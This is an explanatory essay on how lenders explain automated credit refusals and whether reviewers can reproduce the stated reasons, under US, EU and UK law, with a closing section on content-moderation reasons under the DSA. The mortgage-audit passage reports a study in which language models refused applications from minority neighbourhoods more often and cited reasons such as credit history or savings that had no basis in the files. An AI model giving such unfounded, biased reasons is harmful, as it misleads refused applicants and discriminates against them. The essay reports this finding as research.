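In April 2026 the Bureau amended Regulation B, with effect from July 21. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact (when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group), the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule removed the test for disparate impact but left the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected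 characteristic. A refused applicant therefore gets the same notice as before, but it may be less useful to someone who learns from it that the lender relied on a neutral factor that disadvantages their group.

### Whether a person has to review the refusal

Neither the Act's section on reasons nor Regulation B's section on notices gives the applicant a right to human review or to an appeal. An applicant who spots an error can write to the lender or apply again. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports, but correcting a report does not oblige the lender to reconsider the loan.

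Some lenders will offer a review anyway, and then have to decide whose reasons go in the final letter. The commentary covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment:

- If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons come from the score.
- If the applicant passes the score and a person then refuses, the reasons come from what the person reviewed, even if the score had used the same factors.
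- If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses, the reasons come from both.

None of these describes a person who reviews a case after the model has refused it. If the reviewer rejects the model's reason but refuses credit on another ground, a letter citing only the model's reason would misdescribe the reviewer's decision.

Colorado will soon go further than federal law, at least on paper. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, and Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) lists financial and lending services among them. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

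People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, obtain human review and reconsideration. But EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such technology, so its mention of lending does not guarantee a review to every refused borrower. Individuals can't sue, because only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the attorney general must still write rules before it takes effect. Those rules could matter a great deal, because a reviewer who starts from the model's answer will produce much weaker evidence than one who hasn't seen it.

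### Turning a score into a list of reasons

A scorecard makes it easy to find an applicant's weak points, because each factor has its own column. Modern models have no such columns, since the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way round this, for which the company later filed a patent application. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

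1. Group related features into factors that would make sense in a letter. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference to the applicant's values, as in the version of SHAP described earlier, and average each factor's effect on the risk score over every possible order. This average is its Baseline Shapley contribution.
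4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. The averaging over orders matters when factors interact, and Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which it leads to an unhelpful notice. An applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation (they use much of their available credit). Together these add 4 to the risk score, but either alone adds nothing. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

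In half of all orders, credit history switches before utilisation. Its switch adds nothing, and utilisation gets the full 4. In the other half, the reverse happens, so each factor averages 2.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

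A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score more than correcting either of the named ones. If the applicant's score were 3.5 above the limit, correcting a wrong utilisation figure would be enough for approval, while removing the delinquency would not. Yet the notice would give the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure.

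Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the last column fails when either of two problems is enough for the full penalty. The invented lender's published rule works that way. For an applicant who fails both clauses (a) and (b), the last column would show zero for each, so the notice would list neither. The Shapley method would split the refusal equally between the two, so the notice would list both.

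The first step of the procedure, grouping inputs into factors, can also change the main reason. If the lender had grouped credit history and utilisation into one factor called "credit accounts", that factor would have contributed 4 in every order and been listed first on the notice, with the same applicant, model and arithmetic. To reproduce the main reason, a reviewer would need to know the lender's groups as well as its model.

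Some variables are hard to treat separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups a borrower's card balance, credit limit and utilisation because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Changing the balance from $4,500 to $1,000 while leaving the limit at $5,000 and utilisation at 90% would create an impossible record.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

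The reference profile matters as much as the groups. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a profile set at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer values close to the approval line. The first method in the official commentary supports this preference, because it uses applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The original procedure also allows this choice.

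Even when a refused applicant is compared only with applicants who passed, the main reason for the refusal can depend on which of them are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. They first compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then used passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who were using 27% of their available credit on average, and revolving credit became the largest factor.

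Each answer is true of a different comparison. The broad sample is closer to the commentary's example, but the narrower one may be more useful to an applicant who can't erase the delinquency and wants to know how people in the same position got approved. The broad comparison is more useful to someone contesting the decision, because it points to the mistake if the delinquency belongs to another borrower with a similar name.

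Sudjianto and Burakov also separate a factor's share of the score gap from the information it adds about risk. Suppose 10% of people with the applicant's payment record and inquiries default, but 20% of those who also share the applicant's card use do. The odds of default more than double, from 1:9 to 1:4, so card use adds information about risk. For another applicant, whose missed payments already indicate the same financial trouble, card use might add almost nothing, even though it accounts for a large share of the score gap.

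An experienced loan officer reading a file probably asks something like whether the card use is worrying given everything else in the file. The notice is based on a different question, so a blind reviewer could disagree with an accurate notice simply because they had a different idea of what makes a reason important.

Shanklin and colleagues mention that FinRegLab, a research organisation, tested tools for producing these notices in 2023 with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, using different criteria for the reasons disclosed. Since then, the Bureau has dropped its warning about validating such tools, and the researchers discussed here have turned to the question of what a principal reason is. That question has to be settled first, because a test can't show that a tool found the right reasons until someone has decided what would make them right.

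### An audit of mortgage refusals

US lenders report a standard code for each reason they refuse a home loan, which offers a rare chance to compare a model's reasons with a lender's. The nine codes are debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, refusal of mortgage insurance, and "other".

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open language models real applications from 2023 that lenders had refused. Each application came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share to those of a mostly White area with a similar relative income in the same city region, which produced 8,373 pairs. The models had to approve or refuse each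 version and choose codes for every refusal.

Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the versions set in White neighbourhoods. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no such gap. But when it refused both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the other, a difference that an audit of verdicts alone would have missed.

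The differences in particular codes are more revealing. These are some of the larger ones, for applications that the model refused in both versions:

| Model and neighbourhoods | Reason | Original version | White-neighbourhood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | Insufficient cash | 35.3% | 18.0% |
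| Qwen2.5-7B, Black, Illinois | Incomplete application | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | Other | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The applications contained no credit history or information about savings, so the reasons in the second and third rows had no basis in them. The loan-to-value ratio, which measures collateral, was the same in both versions. A lender that put these reasons in a notice would struggle to show that they described factors it had scored. The official commentary also forbids lenders to give "incomplete application" as the reason once they have enough information to decide, and "other" gives the applicant no information.

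Instructing the models to avoid bias and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not reliably help. With the instruction, "other" was significantly more common for the original version in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20 without it.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' codes with those the real lenders had reported. The average Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 across models, states and groups. Extra codes lower the overlap, so it does not measure how often the models found the lender's main reason. If a lender gave one code and a model gave five, including the lender's, the overlap would be only 0.20. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest overlap, gave an average of 4.5 to 6 codes per refusal, so its long lists alone would have kept its score down.

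The missing information also lowered the overlap. The models saw eight facts about each application, and only the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios bear directly on any of the specific codes. If the lender had refused because of a poor credit score, neither a model that stuck to the facts nor a careful human given the same eight could have known. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that having so little information may also have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

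The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and much less capable than those a large lender could use today. The researchers also sent every prompt in a format different from the one used in the models' training, which may have weakened the effect of the fairness instructions in particular.

The lenders' codes are also an imperfect benchmark, because they are the reasons that many lenders with different standards gave for the original refusals. Automated underwriting software had processed all the applications, and nobody decided the cases again without seeing the original decision. Low overlap therefore can't show whether the model, the lender or both gave a reason that a blind reviewer would reject. The comparison between the two versions of each application is more convincing because it needs no benchmark. Whatever the right reasons were, changing the neighbourhood should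 not have introduced credit history as a reason for refusal.

### What a reviewer can reproduce without the scoring rule

The mortgage models had no published rule for a reviewer to apply, and refused borrowers usually don't have one either. The notice provisions of the Act and Regulation B do not require lenders to publish their scoring rules or to measure how often a second person would reach the same reasons. A reviewer's ability to reproduce those reasons depends on what the lender shows them.

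A reviewer who has only the notice and the file can catch a factual error but not a misapplied rule. If the notice gives "length of residence" as the reason and the file shows two years at the current address, the reviewer can confirm the two years with a tenancy agreement. But they can't tell whether two years is too short, because neither the notice nor the file contains the standard.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who also had the internal scorecard could look up the points for each factor, reach the same total of 80, and, if the lender had told them which applicants to use for comparison, work out the same shortfalls. Disagreements would then mostly come from how the reviewer read the documents, such as whether they counted rent as a debt. The lender could measure these disagreements privately and publish the result without revealing the scorecard, but applicants would have to trust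 its figures.

A model built from hundreds of decision trees has no such table. The reviewer could run the software again, but that would only repeat the model's calculation. The lender could instead ask experienced loan officers to read a sample of files blind and pick the main reason for refusal from the list its notices use. This would test whether the model's reasons make sense to people who know lending, which is a weaker test than applying a rule. Two loan officers might also disagree because they would lend to different people, so the lender would first need to compare the officers with each other.

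Suppose the test shows that the model often refuses people because of the age of their car, and that no loan officer ever gives that reason. The commentary requires the letters to state the factors that the model actually scored, so the lender can't give the officers' reasons instead. It can keep sending a reason that no loan officer would give, or it can remove the car's age from the model. If the car's age does predict default, the lender could also add it to the published rule, where applicants could see it before they applied and object if they thought it unfair.

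## Explanation and human review of credit decisions in Europe

Unlike US federal law, European law gives many refused borrowers the right to have a person review the decision. The reviewer may start from the model's answer, though, and no provision requires the lender to find out whether the reviewer would have reached the same reasons without it.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, lists three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The invented lender's refusals meet all three conditions because nobody at the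 lender decides the individual case.

Although Article 22 describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company can make such a decision only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on a contract or consent must offer applicants at least human intervention, a chance to state their view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must provide safeguards, and the CJEU expects them to include at least the same three. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion.

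Article 22 doesn't specify whether the person who intervenes should decide afresh or check the model's work, so a lender can still choose among several of the forms of review that Wachter and colleagues described before the regulation took effect.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

Many banks buy credit scores from other companies. In Germany, a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

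Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank generally doesn't have the information needed to explain the score. The case then returned to the Wiesbaden court, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether German law exempts such scoring.

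The CJEU's ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding made the score itself a decision. The CJEU set no threshold. If banks refused 98% of low scorers, they might have been following the score, or those applicants might have had problems that any loan officer would have noticed. A blind test could separate the two explanations. If officers refused 60% of the same applicants when they couldn't see the score and 98% when they could, the score would clearly account for many of the refusals.

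The ruling allowed OQ to contest her score with SCHUFA, the company that produced it, but it does not oblige a bank to reconsider a loan after SCHUFA corrects a score.

### What Dun & Bradstreet has to explain

In the leading case on explanations, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. During her long attempt to learn why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

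An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and an expert appointed by the court drew up a list of what she should receive:

- the personal data used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
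- the ranges of data that would have earned the same value; and
- scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires, and whether the explanation must be detailed enough for her to verify it.

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of their data the company used. The company must explain even a complex model. Sending the person the algorithm, another complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use them. The CJEU also cited official guidelines under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

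The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at that profile. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or prescribe any test of faithfulness, so someone in CK's position cannot easily know whether the next explanation is true.

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision. Yet the one example it gives of an explanation that might be sufficient is better suited to recourse. A company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Take the applicant from earlier, whose file showed debt payments of $1,800 on an income of $4,000 because it wrongly included a finished car loan. The invented lender could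 truthfully write either of these:

- "We would have approved you if your monthly debt payments had been $1,720 or less."
- "We would have approved you if your monthly income had been at least $4,187."

Only the first would lead the applicant to the list of debts, where the mistake is. But the GDPR also gives people access to their personal data, so a careful applicant could ask for the list and find the car loan anyway.

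Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant receives. The CJEU found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

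### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated processing. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit is broader. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers should be able to obtain human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. If a bank officer weighs a score against other evidence, the decision would probably fall outside Article 22 but would be covered by the Directive.

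Guillem Izquierdo, in *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, divides human intervention under the Directive into three consumer rights: to obtain an explanation, to express a point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the outcome. Article 18(8), as Lawplayer reproduces it, requires a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing. The right to a review of the outcome matters because a bank could otherwise correct the figures and leave the refusal in place.

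According to Muller's presentation on the new rules, the Directive also strictly bans using sensitive personal data or data from social media to assess creditworthiness. This would make a blind test easier to run, since income, expenses and debts are much easier to put in a reviewer's file than someone's browsing or social contacts.

Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that EU countries had to adopt national laws implementing the Directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. These laws matter because a borrower generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank. They may also leave important details open. Muller noted that a German draft bill included all the obligations on creditworthiness assessments but left the duty to explain credit decisions unspecified. German courts could use the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to interpret that duty, at least for decisions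 that also fall under Article 22.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a person made the final decision. But it provides no right to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it will probably add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive for most consumer loans.

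The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a clear timeline in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament adopted its position at first reading on 16 June.

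The Commission proposed delaying the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which depends on that classification. A lender could therefore argue that borrowers cannot use their right under Article 86 until the classification rules apply, and this seems the more natural reading.

### Proposed changes to Article 22, and the UK's new rules

The EU had not amended Article 22 by early December 2026, but the Commission had proposed changes to it in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have dropped this change.

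A later draft kept a narrower change. Under the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), circulated in May, a company could use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. Lenders would find it easier to justify full automation, since a human could make almost any loan decision.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but it still has to negotiate with Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Those negotiations may take a while. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's own talks had paused because of divisions in its largest political group.

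The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make significant decisions by computer alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must still inform people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

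### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Human involvement before a credit decision determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and human intervention afterwards is one of the article's safeguards. The earlier involvement must be more than a formality, or a company could avoid the rules by having someone approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

The guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, and that the CJEU cited in Dun & Bradstreet, require human involvement in a decision to be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a model's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. When someone contests a decision, the reviewer should also consider any new information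 that person supplies.

Time pressure can also make human intervention a formality, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on guidance about such intervention in 2025. A reviewer at the invented lender who has to clear 80 refusals in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. That may be long enough to recompute a debt ratio, but probably not to establish whether the applicant has repaid a car loan.

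The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these ideas in April 2023 in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had investigated. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic and had not adequately explained their qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court treated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions because they affected the work that drivers received. The same test applies to credit decisions, so a lender that claims human review should expect to have to prove it.

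The UK's Information Commissioner warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. But reviewers who did assess the output would also routinely agree with a model that was usually right, so a lender needs to compare their decisions with some made by reviewers who have not seen the model's output.

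A lender can use blind review and still meet the requirement to consider all relevant data, which arguably includes the model's reasoning. The reviewer reads the file and the applicant's comments and records their own verdict and reasons before seeing the model's verdict and reasons. If the two differ, the reviewer can investigate before making the final decision.

### Testing the duties against the measurement

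To calculate a reproduction rate, a lender needs a published rule, a reviewer who doesn't start from the model's answer, and recorded reasons. None of the European provisions requires all three.

| Provision | Published rule? | Reviewer who starts without the model's answer? | Recorded reasons? | Figure for agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No, the person receives an explanation on request | No | No explicit duty on the reviewer | No |
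| Consumer Credit Directive | No, the consumer receives an explanation on request | No | Lenders must document their assessment procedures, but not the reviewer's reasons in each case | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, the person receives the main elements of the decision | No, it provides no review | The lender must be able to explain the decision | No |
| UK rules from 2025 | No | No | No explicit duty on the reviewer | No |

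An explanation sent to one person is a poor substitute for a published rule. The hypothetical lender could tell one applicant that it counts rent as a debt and tell another that it doesn't, and neither would know that the answers conflicted. If the lender published its definition of debt, both applicants and any reviewer could check which answer was right.

Some existing duties come closer to requiring measurement. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles, which include accuracy and fairness. In SCHUFA, the CJEU said that national laws authorising automated decisions must require companies to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

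Lenders usually understand accuracy as how well a model predicts repayment, and measuring that doesn't test the reasons given in their letters. A regulator might argue, however, that a lender can't minimise errors without checking those reasons.

### Should lenders have to measure agreement?

The law could require lenders to take a random sample of credit decisions each year and have human reviewers apply the published rule without seeing the model's reasons. Lenders would then report how often the reviewers reached the model's reasons, and how often two reviewers reached the same reasons as each other. The law would not need to set a minimum rate.

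The best argument for such a duty is that only the lender can produce the figure, since it already has the files, the verdicts and the letters. CK could see that her explanation didn't fit her refusal only because the mismatch was obvious. An applicant given a believable but wrong reason has no such clue, and regulators who see complaints one at a time may never notice the pattern.

The figure would also give courts better evidence about human review. In the Uber case, the judges had to infer from the company's disclosures about its staff's role whether the staff had made a real contribution. A blind test would show directly what reviewers do when they can't copy the model's answer.

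Cost is a serious objection for small lenders. As a rough estimate, a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year would need to test about 370 refusals to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and could add 370 approvals so that reviewers can't guess the model's decision. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every file, the work takes about 490 hours. At €40 an hour, that costs just under €20,000, or 40 cents for each of the year's refusals. A lender with only 500 refusals a year would need about 213 refusals and as many approvals, but would pay around €11,400, or €23 for each of the year's refusals. Small lenders could test fewer files and accept a less precise result, or pool their samples if they use the same scoring product.

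These sums leave out the work of writing a usable rule. A lender whose standard exists only as a model's weights would have to decide which requirements it is willing to make public, and that may take far more work than reading 740 files.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the test than to publishing the rule. The test produces a single percentage, which reveals almost nothing about how a model works, while competitors could copy a lender's limits from a published rule. If regulators received the confidential details, as they can under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, they could check the test. But applicants also need to know the rule to contest a decision, so the lender should publish at least the rule's main clauses and limits.

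Applicants could also game a published rule. Someone with debt payments at 45% of income might move a debt into a relative's name just before applying. The lender would then see a ratio below 43%, although the household was no safer. It could respond by checking bank statements for recent transfers. If the applicant actually paid the debt off, the lender would have no reason to object, because the rule was meant to encourage that.

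Lenders would run the test themselves, and they have more opportunities to game it. They could write clauses so broad that everyone cites the same one, train reviewers to imitate the model, or rerun the test until they got the result they wanted. A regulator could counter some of this by choosing the sample, fixing the definition of a match in advance and occasionally sending the same files to outside reviewers.

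The hardest objection is that reviewers may rarely reach the model's reasons because the model is better than the rule. Suppose the model approves newcomers with 14 months of credit history and a long record of paid rent, and refuses people with longer histories who have recently taken out several loans. If the model predicts repayment well, a lender that wanted reviewers to reach its reasons more often might replace it with a cruder model that would refuse some reliable borrowers. The lender could instead rewrite the rule, adding a clause on recent borrowing and an exception for rent. That would work for patterns people can put into words, but some of a model's accuracy may come from combinations of facts that nobody can summarise in a clause.

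For this reason, a pass mark would be a mistake, at least until lenders have published enough results to show what good human reviewers achieve. A duty to measure is easier to defend, and regulators could start with large lenders, whose costs per refusal are small. They should also track what happens to the appeals. The measurement is worth the money if lenders correct their misleading letters and applicants then send more relevant evidence. Otherwise, the reviewers' time would be better spent on the appeals.

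## Statements of reasons and appeals in content moderation

An online platform that removes a post in the EU has more detailed duties than a lender that refuses a loan. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the platform must publish its rules, explain each removal, review it on request and cooperate with an outside body if the user still disputes it. It must also report how many of its decisions it reverses. But none of these duties requires anyone to check whether a second person would have removed the post for the same reason.

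### One removed post

Suppose a tenant posts this on the invented platform from the earlier sections: "Angela at the letting agency still has our deposits. Here's her number. Ring her until she pays." The platform's model removes the post under clause 9, which bans posting someone's private information.

Article 14 of the DSA covers the rules. Platforms must set out in their terms what they restrict and how they moderate, including their use of algorithms and human review, in clear and unambiguous language. These terms matter far more than the criminal law. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms were enforcing their own terms in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. Article 14 also refers to "any policies" used in moderation, so the tenant could argue that an internal instruction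 to treat work numbers as private belongs in the published terms. The platform might reply that it was only interpreting clause 9. (The researchers behind the Bluesky benchmark met the same problem with unpublished rules.)

The tenant then receives an explanation. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes content or suspends an account. If the platform removes a post under its own terms, it must name the term and explain why the post broke it. It must also give the facts it relied on, state whether software detected the post or took part in the decision, and tell the user how to appeal. A good notice to the tenant might read: "We removed your post under clause 9 because it contains a private person's phone number. Our software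 found the post and removed it."

The word "relied" makes this partly a duty to give the actual reasons for the decision, as in American credit law. The statement must also be as precise as reasonably possible and let the user appeal effectively, but the DSA doesn't expressly require the platform to mark the offending words or list every clause the post breaks.

Article 20 gives the tenant at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The tenant explains that the number is on the agency's website. The reviewer agrees that clause 9 doesn't apply, but upholds the removal under clause 4, on harassment, because the post urges people to keep ringing. The platform must send a reasoned decision, so the tenant should learn about clause 4, but only after losing the appeal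 without a chance to explain that "ring her" was addressed to three flatmates.

The tenant can then take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

| Stage | Clause | Facts | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms (Article 14) | The full set of rules | None, since there is no post yet | A general description |
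| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The term or law relied on, and why the post breaks it | Those the platform relied on | Whether software found the post or helped decide |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | A reasoned decision, with no express duty to compare its clause with the original one | No specific list | A ban on deciding by software alone, with no express duty to describe its role |
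| Outside body (Article 21) | No set format for reasons | No set format | No duty to record it |

The ban on purely automated decisions at the third stage does not specify how much the human has to do, much like the legal test of meaningful human involvement in credit decisions. It also allows the reviewer to see the model's answer first, and an experiment on a related task suggests that this order matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people look through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and report illegal content by choosing a legal provision and explaining the choice. One group worked unaided, another saw a single provision suggested by an AI assistant with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In the two assisted groups, the AI's help was correct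 for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

Seeing a single AI suggestion did not improve people's explanations compared with working unaided, and could make them worse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw one suggestion. The participants were reporting posts, and professional moderators deciding appeals may be harder to mislead. But a moderator who first sees "clause 9: private information" on the screen is in much the same position as the participants given a single suggestion.

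### When the clause changes on review

In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a comment containing a version of the "two buttons" meme. The meme showed a figure with a Turkish flag for a face, unable to choose between denying the Armenian genocide and justifying it. One Facebook moderator thought the comment broke the hate speech rule, and another thought it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the second rule and told the user so.

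After the user appealed, Facebook decided that the correct ground was hate speech. It kept the comment down without telling the user that the ground had changed. The Board overturned the removal and recommended that Facebook notify the user and allow another appeal when it moves to a different rule.

Facebook's internal review would have appeared in a count of appeals as an upheld decision, although the user had argued against a rule that Facebook no longer relied on and the two moderators had disagreed about the clause from the start. A user appealing a removal under "cruel and insensitive" would naturally argue that the joke mocked nobody's suffering, while a user appealing one under "hate speech" would argue that it was satire about denial, which is closer to the argument that eventually succeeded.

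The ground for a decision can also change in disputes about posts that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about a Russian missile attack. A media organisation, International Media Support, disputed the video under TikTok's misinformation policy. The Centre decided that it broke the policy on AI-generated content. International Media Support won the dispute despite citing a different policy, although the video was still online in mid-April. If TikTok had looked only at whether the video was misinformation, it could have rejected the complaint without considering the policy that applied.

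In many reviews, the reviewer applies the same clause as the platform. A Czech photographer complained to the Centre that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Centre applied the same nudity policy but disagreed with Meta about what it required. It recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. To learn from this dispute, a platform would need to look at how its software handles blurring, whereas the meme case points to an unclear boundary between two rules.

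### What the public database contains

Article 24(5) of the DSA requires platforms, apart from the smallest, to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. Each entry covers one moderation decision and gives the type of restriction, whether it was based on the law or the platform's terms, a category such as hate speech or scams, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Entries also have space for the term the platform applied and a description of the facts. Platforms must leave out personal data, and the entry doesn't include the post itself.

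For the tenant's post, the entry might give the category as privacy, the ground as clause 9 and the facts as "contains private information about another person". A researcher could count it with that month's other privacy removals and see how many were decided by software. But nobody could use it to decide the case again, because without the post a reviewer can't tell that the phone number belonged to a business or that the text urged people to keep ringing. Even a perfectly specific entry would have this limit, because the platform's description reflects its own view of what mattered.

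Many entries also fall short of what the format allows. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, that the structure did not fully fit what platforms needed to report, and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. Platforms may have improved since then. Better entries would make the counts more reliable, but reviewers would still need to see the posts.

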